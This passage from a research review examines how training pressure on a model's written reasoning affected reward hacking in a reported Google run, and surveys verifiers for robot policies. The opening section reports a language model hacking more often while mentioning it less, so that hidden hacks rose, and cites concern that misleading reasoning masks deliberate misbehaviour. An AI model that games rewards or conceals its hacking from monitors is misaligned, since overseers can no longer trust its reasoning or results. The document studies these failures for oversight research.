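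Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google describes pressure on the reasoning and not a judge trained jointly with the policy, so the run does not show what joint training does. As training went on:

- Terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent.
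- Features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The model was probably hacking more, though counting only the terms would have suggested it was hacking less. If hacks rose in line with the solution features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to 46.

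Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, Google had a similar run for comparison, in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The comparison does not show that the pressure caused the rise in hack-like solutions, since ordinary training on a flawed reward can have the same effect.

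Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidentally training on written reasoning. It argues that misleading reasoning can make deliberate misbehaviour look like a mistake, and that later models may partly inherit the problem if developers use the affected model to start their training. But it notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on written reasoning.

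### How robotics researchers test verifiers

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robot policies, where a verifier is anything that scores a robot's behaviour, including judges and certificates. It finds a trade-off between availability, meaning how easily, early and often verdicts can be obtained, and credibility, meaning how much a high score reveals about the task.

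People can judge almost any task, but their time is expensive. Formal rules take little compute to apply and can provide proofs, but only when their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings hold. Learned judges can score every frame of a video but may fail on unfamiliar data. The signals that need the least extra compute are those the robot's own model already produces, such as its uncertainty about an action, but these can look good during a failure the model does not detect.

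How accurate a verifier needs to be depends on its use:

| Use of the score | Does a search expose its errors? | What the verifier needs | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting training data | No | Good average accuracy, with each type of error counted separately | The policy learns from failures |
| Ranking policies | No | Good average accuracy and calibration | The wrong version goes into use |
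| Rewarding a policy | Yes | No exploitable region | The policy satisfies the verifier without doing the task |
| Blocking actions during operation | Yes | No exploitable region, and fast verdicts | Damaged hardware |

Wan and colleagues note that evidence of such exploitation of simple checks on a task's final state has so far come from language models, not robots.

The literature describes three ways to measure a verifier's own errors. The simplest is to check its agreement with human labels on a fixed set of recorded attempts. This measure can become outdated as the policy changes, as it did for the mathematics judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. The second is to measure the performance of a policy trained with the verifier, which requires a separate way to judge success and depends on the training algorithm. The third is to search for behaviour that the verifier scores wrongly,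 which comes closest to what training does. DeepSeek's contest results combine elements of the last two measures, while the votes for Kimi K2 reflect only the performance of the trained policy. The survey also proposes nine metrics that would let outsiders check a developer's claims about a verifier.

Eureka, one of the systems in the survey, uses an outside measure of success, which can keep a reward useful as it changes. A language model writes reward functions as code, and Eureka trains a policy with each one. It then ranks the functions by the simulator's measure of success and modifies the best. The rewards and policies both change, but neither can affect the measure used to select them. By contrast, Code-as-Monitor, which generates rules for monitoring robots, tests only whether the code runs, not whether a rule matches what the task requires.

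### Guarantees that policy updates can break

Some robot verifiers have a statistical guarantee based on conformal prediction. Engineers run a predictor on held-out cases with known outcomes, record its errors and use, for example, the 95th percentile of those errors as a margin. About 95 per cent of later outcomes will then fall within that margin of the prediction, even if the predictor is poor. This holds only if the held-out and later cases come from the same source, and Wan and colleagues point out that training a policy against the verifier breaks this condition.

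Suppose a verifier predicts the clearance between a robot's gripper and an obstacle, and its error is at most 2 centimetres in 95 per cent of held-out runs. In the other 5 per cent, it predicts far more clearance than there is. Rewarding the policy for predicted clearance will make those runs more common. If they grow to 30 per cent of all runs, the error will be at most 2 centimetres in only 70 per cent, even though the verifier has not changed.

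Engineers can recalibrate on new runs after each policy update, much as Prashant and Easwaran recomputed their bounds. Joint training also changes the verifier, which is another reason to recalibrate. Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for some difference between the calibration data and the data seen in use, but engineers would need to know how much training might change the policy.

Updating the judge also makes stored rewards outdated. PEBBLE, which learns a reward model from human comparisons, recalculates the rewards for stored experience whenever it updates that model. This keeps the rewards consistent with the current judge but does not make the judge more accurate.

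The survey also identifies a gap in work on barrier functions. So and colleagues derive a barrier from an existing policy's value function, which here measures how close the policy will come to violating safety. Their theorem covers the exact value function, but their experiments use a neural network approximation without separately verifying the barrier's conditions. Tan and colleagues separately extend the guarantee to approximations whose error stays within a limit, and provide metrics for checking a learned function against their theorem.
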